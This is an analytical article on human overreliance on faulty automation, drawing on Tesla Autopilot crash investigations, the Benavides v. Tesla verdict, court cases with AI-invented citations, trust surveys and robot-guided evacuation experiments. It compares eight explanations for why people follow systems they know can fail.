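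| Type of crash | Crashes | Possible mistake by the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something in its path | 211 | Not watching, or expecting the car to react |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | Using Autopilot in unsuitable conditions |
| The driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 | Believing that the car was still steering |

In the last group, drivers had turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autopilot's steering, which left the cruise control on. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off. These drivers may have known that Autopilot was fallible, but they were mistaken about whether it was still steering, and a warning that it can fail does not correct that mistake.

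The crashes into something ahead are better evidence about reliance. For 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it was at least ten. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers about 134 metres in five seconds, while an alert driver on a dry road needs roughly 90 to stop. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. If the two sets of crashes are alike, more than a third of drivers must have had at least five seconds to see the hazard and still braked in the last second or not at all.

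NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, even though they had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were. Its closing summary also describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The evidence is stronger for the first conclusion, because logs and video record when a driver braked or steered but not what the driver believed. A driver looking at a phone can leave the same record as one who watches a lorry cross the road, confident that the car will brake.

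Both explanations can be true, because people who trust a system may feel freer to look away. To separate them, we would need to know how often the same people look away when driving without assistance. NHTSA's crash analysis doesn't include that comparison.

Ullrich and colleagues mention a man in China whose Tesla hit a parked car while he was not concentrating on the traffic. He believed that he had bought a self-driving car and assumed that it would recognise dangers and react. Other Chinese customers reported that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel during demonstrations. If these accounts are accurate, nobody had made the system's limits clear to such buyers, so they were not disregarding a known limit. NHTSA was similarly concerned that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate the system.

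### Why crashes can't show how often people rely too much

A crash enters the records only if both the system and the driver failed to prevent it. Suppose Autopilot misses 1,000 obstacles. In 980 cases the driver is watching the road and brakes in time, and in the other 20 the driver crashes without braking. An investigator who sees only the crashes will find only inattentive drivers, even though 98% of all the drivers were supervising the system properly.

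NHTSA's figure of 82% therefore does not mean that 82% of Autopilot users fail to watch the road. Differences in crash severity could distort the figure further. The crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States set off airbags. Drivers who brake late but hard may hit the obstacle too slowly to set off these devices, so Tesla is less likely to learn of their crashes. NHTSA had other sources, but it still concluded that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain.

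The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called for standardised data collection from automated vehicles in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), which would help with part of this problem. But even a complete list of crashes would leave out the occasions when a driver looked away and nothing happened. Estimating how often people rely too much on automation requires a sample of ordinary journeys, including those in which the driver took over in time.

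### The driver in Benavides v. Tesla

Court cases cover few people but can show in more detail what each of them knew. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026)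 reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

The fullest account of what McGee knew comes from Tesla (2025), in its motion against the verdict. This is one party's selection of the evidence, but much of it consists of his own admissions:

- He knew that he was responsible for controlling the car, even with Autopilot on.
- He had driven that road dozens of times and knew that the car stopped at the stop sign only when he braked.
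- He had never read the owner's manual.
- Autopilot had previously locked him out for not keeping his hands on the wheel.

Tesla also lists one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash. One warned the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator, that the cruise control would not brake while he kept it there.

McGee nevertheless told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much". According to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*, he had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. Tesla says no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision at that speed with the driver pressing the accelerator. If so, McGee overestimated the car, which is overtrust in the narrow sense.

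McGee's two beliefs did not contradict each other. Recognising a stop sign and braking for an obstacle are separate functions, and he could know that the car lacked the first while counting on the second. Lee and See would call this functional specificity, but McGee was wrong about one of the functions. He would not have learned of his mistake from the lockouts, which were penalties for how he held the wheel and were unrelated to how well the car could brake. The alert about the accelerator was the closest thing to a relevant warning, but it concerned the cruise control, which is separate from emergency braking. He may also have missed it, since he was looking for his phone at the time of the crash.

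It is harder to say how much this belief contributed to the crash. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and some bend down to look for them. Trust in the car might explain why McGee took his eyes off the road, or why he kept them off for so long, but the trial could not show what he would have done in a car without Autopilot. Tesla argues that he was simply reckless, and points out that he was driving well above the speed limit, which Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* gives as 45 miles an hour.

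McGee's testimony is also a judgement in hindsight, like the answers of the participants in the smoke-filled corridor who said that following the robot meant they had trusted it. He had a reason to want the blame shared, although he had already settled the Benavides family's lawsuit against him. Still, when the judge allowed the case to go to trial, she cited his expectations as one reason why his admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters.

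The 33% is a share of legal responsibility, not a measure of how far trust in Autopilot caused the crash. The plaintiffs had also argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads, monitored drivers better and given clearer warnings. A juror could accept any of these arguments without deciding what McGee was thinking.

The driver's hands had been on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, so the monitoring system registered him as in control. NHTSA found the same weakness in other crashes. Forced checking can fail when people can meet the requirement without doing what it is meant to ensure.

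### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have more time than drivers and a nearly perfect way to check what an AI system tells them, because they can look up whether a case exists. In June 2023, a federal court in New York ruled on a filing in *Mata v. Avianca* that contained ten cases that ChatGPT had invented. The story received wide publicity, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had hoped it would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake.

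*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It also includes some in which the use of AI was only alleged. Later counts come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), from the database itself, and from the software company Vaquill AI, which consulted the database in October 2026.

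| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | About 712 | 2.7 |
| 8 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

Publicity did not stop the problem, but the table can't show whether it made people more careful. The number of decisions depends on how many people use AI for court filings, how often they fail to check its output, and how often someone notices. If 20 times as many people used AI and the share who failed to check fell by half, there would still be ten times as many cases. Opponents and judges have also had more reason to look for false citations since the first scandals, and automated tools, including one by Charlotin, now help them. The daily averages are also based on when decisions entered the database, not when courts wrote them.

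Charlotin states that he does not track all false citations or all AI use in court. His records omit filings with invented cases that nobody noticed and filings in which the AI's citations were correct. An analyst at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that new cases appeared so fast that the data became outdated almost immediately.

The headline count is also weaker evidence about lawyers than many readers assume. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the database on 8 May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and only 18 concerned lawyers. The rest included a court decision annulling a Quebec arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. Someone without legal training may never have heard of *Mata v. Avianca* and may not know how to look up a case.

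Even for lawyers, the database records the tool, the false material and the penalty, but has no category for what the person knew. Lawyers filing in 2026 had probably heard that chatbots invent cases, but some may have thought that specialised products were different. Four of those 50 entries name a tool, and three of those tools were made for legal work. Four entries are too few to show how common this is, but they fit the idea that people can accept a warning about one kind of AI without applying it to another.

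Lawyers who are caught face penalties, so their explanations are poor evidence of what they believed. One lawyer in New York blamed viruses and malware on his computer, and the court fined him $1,500. Courts have also begun to require checks in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This at least makes lawyers declare that they have checked, but a declaration doesn't prove that they checked attentively, just as a hand on the steering wheel doesn't prove that a driver is paying attention.

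### When better systems make checking less worthwhile

Accepting an AI system's answers without checking them is sometimes reasonable, and becomes more so as systems improve. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools for legal research. At the lower rate, someone who accepted ten answers without checking would have an 84% chance of accepting at least one hallucination, if the errors were independent. Few lawyers could justify that risk, though rates published in 2025 are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

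If a better tool invents one citation in 100, a brief with 20 citations still has an 18% chance of containing an invented one. If checking them all takes an hour of the lawyer's time, worth $300, checking pays when the average loss from filing a brief with an invented citation exceeds about $1,650. With a tool that invents one in 1,000, the chance falls to 2% and the threshold rises to about $15,000. The dollar penalties among the 50 decisions ranged from $1,000 to $17,200, and many people received only a warning.

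A lawyer who considered only the fines might therefore reasonably stop checking the better tool's citations. But a false citation can also lose the client's case or damage the lawyer's reputation, and professional duties do not depend on whether checking saves money. The calculation also covers only invented cases. A tool can cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, and checking for that takes longer than confirming that the case exists.

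Drivers stand to lose far more than the cat owners with the pet feeder, so watching the road remains worthwhile even if the system rarely fails. But drivers who rarely see a failure have little to prompt them to keep watching. The cat owners checked the feeder less and less after it had worked well for only a few weeks.

### What people say about trust and checking

Surveys can reach people whom crash records and court decisions leave out. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent one, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. According to Bailiwick Express, the survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% used them regularly.

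Among employees, 53% were willing to trust AI for work, either by relying on its output or by giving it information. Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees who used AI how they treated its output. Two of the questions sound almost like opposites:

| Question | Never | Less often | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often have you relied on AI output without evaluating the information? | 34% | 24% (rarely) | 42% (sometimes to very often) |
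| How often do you verify the accuracy of AI output before using it? | 4% | 40% (rarely or sometimes) | 56% (most of the time or always) |

The researchers report in their summary that two in three employees had relied on AI without evaluating its output. This is correct, but it includes the 24% who said they rarely did so. Answers to the second question were more favourable, with more than half saying they usually check the output. Both answers can be true of the same person, such as someone who checks most reports but once forwarded an AI-written email without reading it closely.

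Neither question mentions what was at stake. Someone who accepts an AI's suggested title for a presentation has little to gain from checking it, so the 66% can't be the share of people who rely on AI too much. But some people thought unchecked output had caused problems, since 56% said that AI had led them to make mistakes at work. The survey doesn't show whether they checked more carefully afterwards, which we would need to know.

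The answers also depend on memory and honesty. Gillespie and colleagues note that even in an anonymous survey, people may understate behaviour that makes them look bad. People may also mean different things by "verifying", from a quick glance to looking up every fact. Nobody can report a mistake they never noticed, so people who check least may know of the fewest errors.

The researchers used the same survey responses to model how trust relates to "critical engagement", which combines verifying output with four related habits, such as considering a tool's limitations. People who trusted AI more engaged less critically (a coefficient of −0.24), while those who knew more about AI and felt able to use it well engaged more critically (0.41). These figures come from a single survey, so they don't show what causes what. Trust may make people check less, or people who check may find errors and lose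 trust.

Of the employees with some training or education in AI, 53% said they engaged critically most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without. But the trained employees also reported more inappropriate or complacent use (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. That category includes breaking company rules and hiding the use of AI, so it measures more than unchecked reliance. The results still suggest that people who learn about AI's limits can become more careful in some ways and less responsible in others.

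In the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust in it fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people lowered their expectations after experiencing errors. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and many respondents in 2022 were judging tools they had never used. If they are right, employees responded to AI's mistakes much as people did in the first maze experiment, where many lost trust in a robot but still chose it again.

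## Why knowing about a fault often fails to change behaviour

Researchers have proposed at least eight explanations for why people keep using systems they know to be faulty. All of them predict that some people will do this, so another example can't show which is right. The explanations differ in what would have to change, besides people's knowledge of the fault, before they stopped using the system.

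### The system still seems better than no help

Reasonable reliance depends on comparing r with q, and learning of a fault lowers only r. People who rate their own chances as low can therefore accept that a system is faulty and still prefer it. Wagner and colleagues explain the results of the maze with a cash bonus in this way, writing that participants who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they considered it better than no guidance.

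The participants' comments, as Robinette and colleagues summarise them, give this account little support. Of the 42 people who chose the failed robot again, 20 did not say that they trusted it. Twelve of those 20 were curious, and only two said that the robot did better than they would alone. Seven of the 22 who said they trusted the robot also gave that reason. So the belief that a poor guide is better than none was more common among people who still trusted the robot.

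If this explanation is right, people should rely less on a faulty system when they learn that they do well alone, or when they can see a good alternative. The simulated evacuations fit this prediction, since people were least likely to follow a robot that had made an error if they could see a crowd or a sign to follow instead. The tissue-sample experiments fit it less well, because people who copied the AI's wrong labels would have had to badly underestimate how well they could do alone.

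The maze experiments could not test the explanation directly because everyone in each experiment read the same figure for how people fared without a robot. A better test would have people escape from several mazes alone, show a random half of them their scores, and then have the same robot fail in front of everyone. If the explanation is right, those who know they scored well should be the quickest to stop using the robot.

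### The error seems to be a one-off, or to belong to another task

Wagner and colleagues also suggest that people in the smoke-filled corridor may not have taken the detour as a sign of how the robot would behave in an evacuation. They might have thought the detour was a chance lapse, or that escorting visitors and evacuating a building were separate skills.

More errors would help to distinguish these beliefs. Suppose two people start with a Beta(9,1) prior, so both expect the robot to succeed 90% of the time. The first counts every detour as evidence about the evacuation, so their estimate falls to 82% after one detour and 69% after three. The second considers evacuation a separate skill and stays at 90% after any number of detours. After one detour, the estimates differ by only eight points, which a small experiment would probably miss.

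Researchers could vary both the number of errors a robot makes and whether it makes them while guiding people to a meeting or during a fire drill. People who dismissed one detour as a lapse should start to doubt the robot after three, wherever they occur. If people instead treat guiding someone to a meeting and leading an evacuation as separate tasks, only errors in the drill should make them doubt it.

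The evidence is mixed. Operators in the process-control experiment seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnoses as separate functions. But in the virtual office, most people abandoned the robot after one detour in a different task. In the two mazes, only 12 of the 73 people who reused a failed robot wrote that they expected it to do better next time.

Ullrich and colleagues point out that people can also generalise too readily. Someone may assume that a system that works in one situation will work in another, and then decide it is useless when it fails in the second. To explain the corridor result, we would need to know why people there judged the two tasks separately when people in the virtual office did not.

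### Stress hides the alternatives

Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline may make people focus on the most obvious way out, which in the corridor was where the robot was pointing. People in this state might not consider the robot's record or realise that they had another option, so knowing about an earlier error would make no difference.

They support this with a 2008 report on behaviour in building fires by Erica Kuligowski of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which they cite for the claim that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. They also suggest that stress hormones may be the cause, citing a 1991 paper by Driskell and Salas. That paper was about decisions in groups, but participants in the corridor were alone.

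Nayyar and Wagner cite another of Kuligowski's findings, that people rarely panic in emergencies and tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. This gives us less reason to assume that people who follow a robot are too frightened to think. They may be looking for someone who seems to know what to do. They could still have narrowed attention, since a calm person can also miss an exit sign.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reports that many people assume an alarm is false and do nothing. Six hours into the evacuation of the World Trade Center after the 1993 bombing, some people were still at their desks. People who are waiting to find out whether an alarm is real may accept the first clear instruction they get, whether or not they are afraid.

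The same article notes that fight-or-flight responses occur only when people believe they may be in danger. Participants in the corridor gave the emergency low scores for realism, which weakens the stress explanation. Many missed the exit sign, as you would expect if stress had narrowed their attention, but a robot with bright red lights could have distracted them even if they weren't stressed. Stress also can't explain why people accept faulty advice in calm tasks, such as labelling tissue samples.

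Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the corridor experiment with and without the smoke and alarm, and making the exit sign as conspicuous as the robot for half of each group. Eye trackers and heart-rate monitors would show who looked at the sign and who was under stress. If stress narrows attention, people should miss the ordinary sign more often when the alarm is sounding. The robot's appearance is enough to explain the behaviour if people miss the sign just as often without the alarm.

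### People obey the robot, or the experimenter

The researchers suggested in 2016 that the robot had become an authority figure. The 2021 article recommends designing evacuation robots to look and act like one, with beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands. It argues that people who would otherwise stay put may need this to start moving. But people who obey a robot because of its manner will also obey it when it is wrong.

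Nobody knows how much a label can add to a robot's authority. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a robot with a sign calling it a "child-care robot". The drone experiments suggest that a machine can influence people without a commanding presence, since a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid did. But those participants were asking for an opinion at a desk, and a robot giving orders in a corridor may have a different effect.

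People may also follow a faulty robot because they are obeying the experimenter. If so, they should follow it less often when they don't know they are in a study, whatever the robot looks like. The dormitory experiment fits this explanation, because most students who met the plain robot alone left it outside. Comments from the Hertfordshire house also fit, because some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

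Wagner and colleagues report that the group told by the experimenter that the robot had broken down still accepted its guidance, but this result is harder to interpret. Participants who wanted to obey the experimenter could have taken the announcement as a reason to ignore the robot, or they could have assumed that a robot still giving directions was part of the experiment and that they were supposed to follow it.

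A fire drill in an office building would help to show whether people are obeying the robot or the experimenter, because the people in it would not think of themselves as participants. A person, a robot with emergency markings or a plain robot could lead visitors to a meeting by the same detour and then direct them during the drill. Researchers could compare these visitors with volunteers who knew they were in a study. If the robot's authority matters, people in both settings should follow the marked robot more often than the plain one. If people are obeying the experimenter, the volunteers should follow more often than the visitors, whichever guide they have.

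### People do not feel in danger

Wagner and colleagues define risk as the possible loss times its probability, and compare it with how much risk a person is willing to accept. Learning about a fault raises only the probability. If the possible loss is small enough, the risk stays acceptable even after a large increase in probability, so the person doesn't change what they do.

Suppose two people learn that a fault has raised a robot's chance of failure from 2% to 20%. Both will follow it as long as the risk, calculated as the chance of failure multiplied by the harm from a wrong turn, is below 5. One thinks a wrong turn could do 100 units of harm, so the risk rises from 2 to 20 and they stop following. The other thinks the fire is staged and a wrong turn would do only 10 units of harm, so the risk rises from 0.2 to 2 and they keep following.

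This explanation predicts that people will pay more attention to a fault when they have more to lose. The results of the maze experiments fit this prediction, since fewer people kept a failed robot when survival was at stake than when money was, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. Some people stayed with a failed robot out of curiosity, which also fits the explanation.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest the opposite, that feeling in danger may increase overtrust. They base this on the difference between the corridor and the virtual evacuations. But people in the corridor probably did not feel much danger.

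The virtual-reality simulation with a suit that makes injuries painful could test both ideas if half the participants wore the suit with the pain switched off. If people follow faulty robots because they feel safe, fewer should follow when the pain is on. If fear narrows their attention or makes them more trusting, more should follow.

Autopilot crashes show that people also rely on faulty systems when the danger is real. But a driver whose car has steered well for months may feel as safe as a student in an experiment who assumes that the researchers won't let anyone get hurt. If so, reminding drivers that the system can fail may change their behaviour less than reminding them of the harm a failure could cause.

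### Checking takes effort

People may know how often a system fails but still have to work to find out whether it is failing now. Ullrich and colleagues link the cat owners' behaviour to instant rewards, since the owners could enjoy an excursion that day, while harm to the cat was only possible. Skipping a check can seem minor, especially when skipping the last one had no bad consequences.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people who don't stop to think may fall back on a general impression of AI as a competent partner. They propose making people think first and showing the AI's advice only on request.

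If effort is the obstacle, people should rely less on a system when checking becomes quicker, even if they learn nothing new about its faults. A general warning should have little effect, because it doesn't make checking easier. The cat owners and the lawyers who used invented citations fit this explanation, since both could have found the failures but would have had to give something up to look for them.

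This explanation fits the tissue samples less well, because participants could check the AI's label by looking at the picture. It also can't show why people deferred to the robot in the drone task, where they couldn't check its answer.

Researchers could test whether effort stops people from checking AI answers by giving everyone the same answers, with sources that open immediately for some people and after 30 seconds for others. Half of each group would also see a warning. If effort is the obstacle, the warning should help mainly those whose sources open immediately.

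### The machine can share the blame

Booth and colleagues used diffusion of responsibility to explain why students let in a robot they thought might be a bomb. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that this diffusion can also involve the robot itself, so that people can share the blame and guilt with it if something goes badly wrong.

People will probably rely less on a machine when they expect to answer for the result themselves. The effect of knowing about a fault is harder to predict, because a faulty machine is easier to blame, but so are people who knew about the fault and relied on the machine.

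The evidence only weakly supports this explanation. The robot in the drone task told participants that the decisions were theirs, but they still usually changed their answers when it disagreed. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car. Neither case rules the explanation out, because neither shows what people would have done with less responsibility. It is least plausible for people evacuating alone, since blaming the robot wouldn't protect them from the fire.

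People may also say afterwards that they were only following instructions, because it sounds better, even if they weren't thinking about responsibility at the time. An experiment could avoid this problem by telling one randomly chosen group beforehand that they would have to justify each decision in person, and telling another that the system's maker would answer for any mistakes. If shared blame matters, the first group should follow bad advice less often. But having to justify decisions may also make people think harder, so researchers would need a third group who had to explain their reasoning without being held responsible for the result.

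### The machine seems more intelligent

Holbrook and colleagues argue that people changed their answers in the drone task partly because they considered the robot intelligent. On this explanation, a high opinion of the machine outweighs a person's doubts about it. This overlaps with the idea that a faulty system is better than no help, but in that case a low opinion of oneself is enough to make someone rely on the system. In the online experiment, people were more likely to switch the more capable they thought the robot was relative to themselves, so their opinions of the robot and of themselves may both have contributed.

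Changes in confidence offer some further support, since people who switch only to conform have no reason to feel surer of their new answer. In the online experiment, the average confidence of those who switched rose from 50 to 54 out of 100, and it rose more among those who considered the robot intelligent. But in the laboratory experiment, confidence did not rise, and ratings of intelligence did not predict how it changed. Holbrook and colleagues accept that people may also have had other motives to conform.

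A machine can make an error without seeming less intelligent. Holbrook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot reacted to its own mistake with humanlike expressions and tone of voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no mistake. The researchers thought this was because the robot seemed to understand what had happened. If they are right, a robot could gain trust by reacting well to a fault it still has.

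This explanation fits the Hertfordshire experiment and the experiment on physicians' dosing decisions less well, because people generally followed the system regardless of how reliable they thought it was.

People might defer to the robot because they overestimate it or because they underestimate themselves. Researchers could test this by showing some participants the robot's past scores and others their own before the drone task. Those who defer because they overestimate the robot should stop when they learn that it only guesses, and those who defer because they underestimate themselves should stop when they learn that they are right about 70% of the time.

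### Trust that people infer from what they did

Several of these explanations depend on what people say about their trust, but researchers often ask about trust only after people have acted. People may then infer how much they trusted a robot from whether they followed it, as Wagner and colleagues think participants in the corridor did. Ullrich and colleagues mention a related idea, dissonance theory, which says that people may change a belief that conflicts with what they have done.

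Survey questions can encourage people to infer their trust from their own choices. The maze questionnaire, for example, included the statement "My decision to use the robot shows that I trusted the robot". In the second round of the two mazes, 43 of the 73 people who had reused a failed robot said they trusted it, compared with 3 of the 47 who had stopped using it. These answers could mean that trust guided people's choices or that people inferred their trust from those choices.

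Not everyone made that inference, since 30 people said they had used the robot without trusting it. Most of them were curious, which gave them another explanation for using it. People in a smoky corridor may find it harder to think of another explanation. In the study that used short stories about trust, participants tended to invent reasons for their answers when they had trouble relating a story to ordinary life. Following a robot through smoke is also far from ordinary life, so people may invent reasons for doing that too.

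People's accounts may also leave out part of what they did. The 2021 article reports that people's recorded movements in simulated evacuations often conflicted with their own accounts. Some people seem to have started towards the robot's exit before turning round to follow the crowd. A questionnaire about only their final choice would miss this hesitation.

Asking people about trust before the emergency could remind them of the robot's error and change what they do. Researchers could instead ask only a random half of participants before the alarm, and the other half just after they start following the robot, before anyone knows whether it is right. If nearly everyone follows, as people have in real buildings, the two groups should be comparable. Higher trust in the second group would then suggest that following the robot had raised it, although the alarm itself might also have an effect.

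### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table lists what should and should not reduce reliance if that explanation alone were at work. The second and fourth explanations each have two versions, which the table lists separately because their predictions differ.

| Explanation | Reliance should fall when | Reliance should change little when |
|---|---|---|
| Better than no help | People learn that they do well alone | Only the machine's appearance changes |
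| A one-off error | The error happens again | A single error remains the only one |
| An error in another task | The system fails at the present task | It fails again at the old task |
| Stress hides alternatives | The other exit is as conspicuous as the robot | People learn of more past errors |
| The robot has authority | It loses its official markings and manner | The experimenters leave |
| People obey the experimenter | They do not know they are in a study | Only the robot's markings change |
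| No feeling of danger | People believe they could be hurt | The chance of a harmless failure rises |
| Checking takes effort | Checking becomes quicker | A warning leaves checking just as slow |
| Shared blame | People must answer for the result | Only the machine's accuracy changes |
| The machine seems intelligent | People see that it performs badly | They learn only their own score |

### Which explanations can be true together

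Following a faulty system can be reasonable given a person's beliefs. They may think the system is still better than no help, or that its error is weak evidence about how it will perform on the present task. In both cases they think r is greater than q, as does someone who considers the machine more intelligent than they are. These beliefs may be wrong, but better information about the machine or about their own ability could correct them.

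Stress and authority are different because they may not involve trust. Someone who sees only one way out isn't choosing to trust the robot, and someone who obeys an experimenter may have no opinion of the robot. Telling these people more about the robot's faults might make them trust it less without changing what they do. Making the other exit obvious, or telling them clearly that they are free to leave the robot, could work better.

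Some of these explanations conflict. A person can't follow the robot both because fear has narrowed their attention and because they feel perfectly safe. Someone who wants to share the blame must think something could go wrong, so they can't feel perfectly safe either. The explanations could still apply to different people in the same experiment, since some participants may believe the fire is real while others recognise that it is staged.

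Other explanations reinforce each other. For example, people who want to please the experimenter can act on that wish more easily when the emergency seems staged. A system that has worked well for weeks can seem both more capable and less worth checking.

When people have more than one reason to follow a faulty system, an experiment that removes only one of them can be misleading. Suppose that 80% of people in a corridor miss the exit sign, 80% want to please the experimenter, and the two are independent. If either reason is enough to make someone follow, 96% will follow. Making the sign obvious would reduce this only to 80%, and so would sending the experimenter away, so neither reason would seem to matter much, even though nobody would follow if researchers did both.
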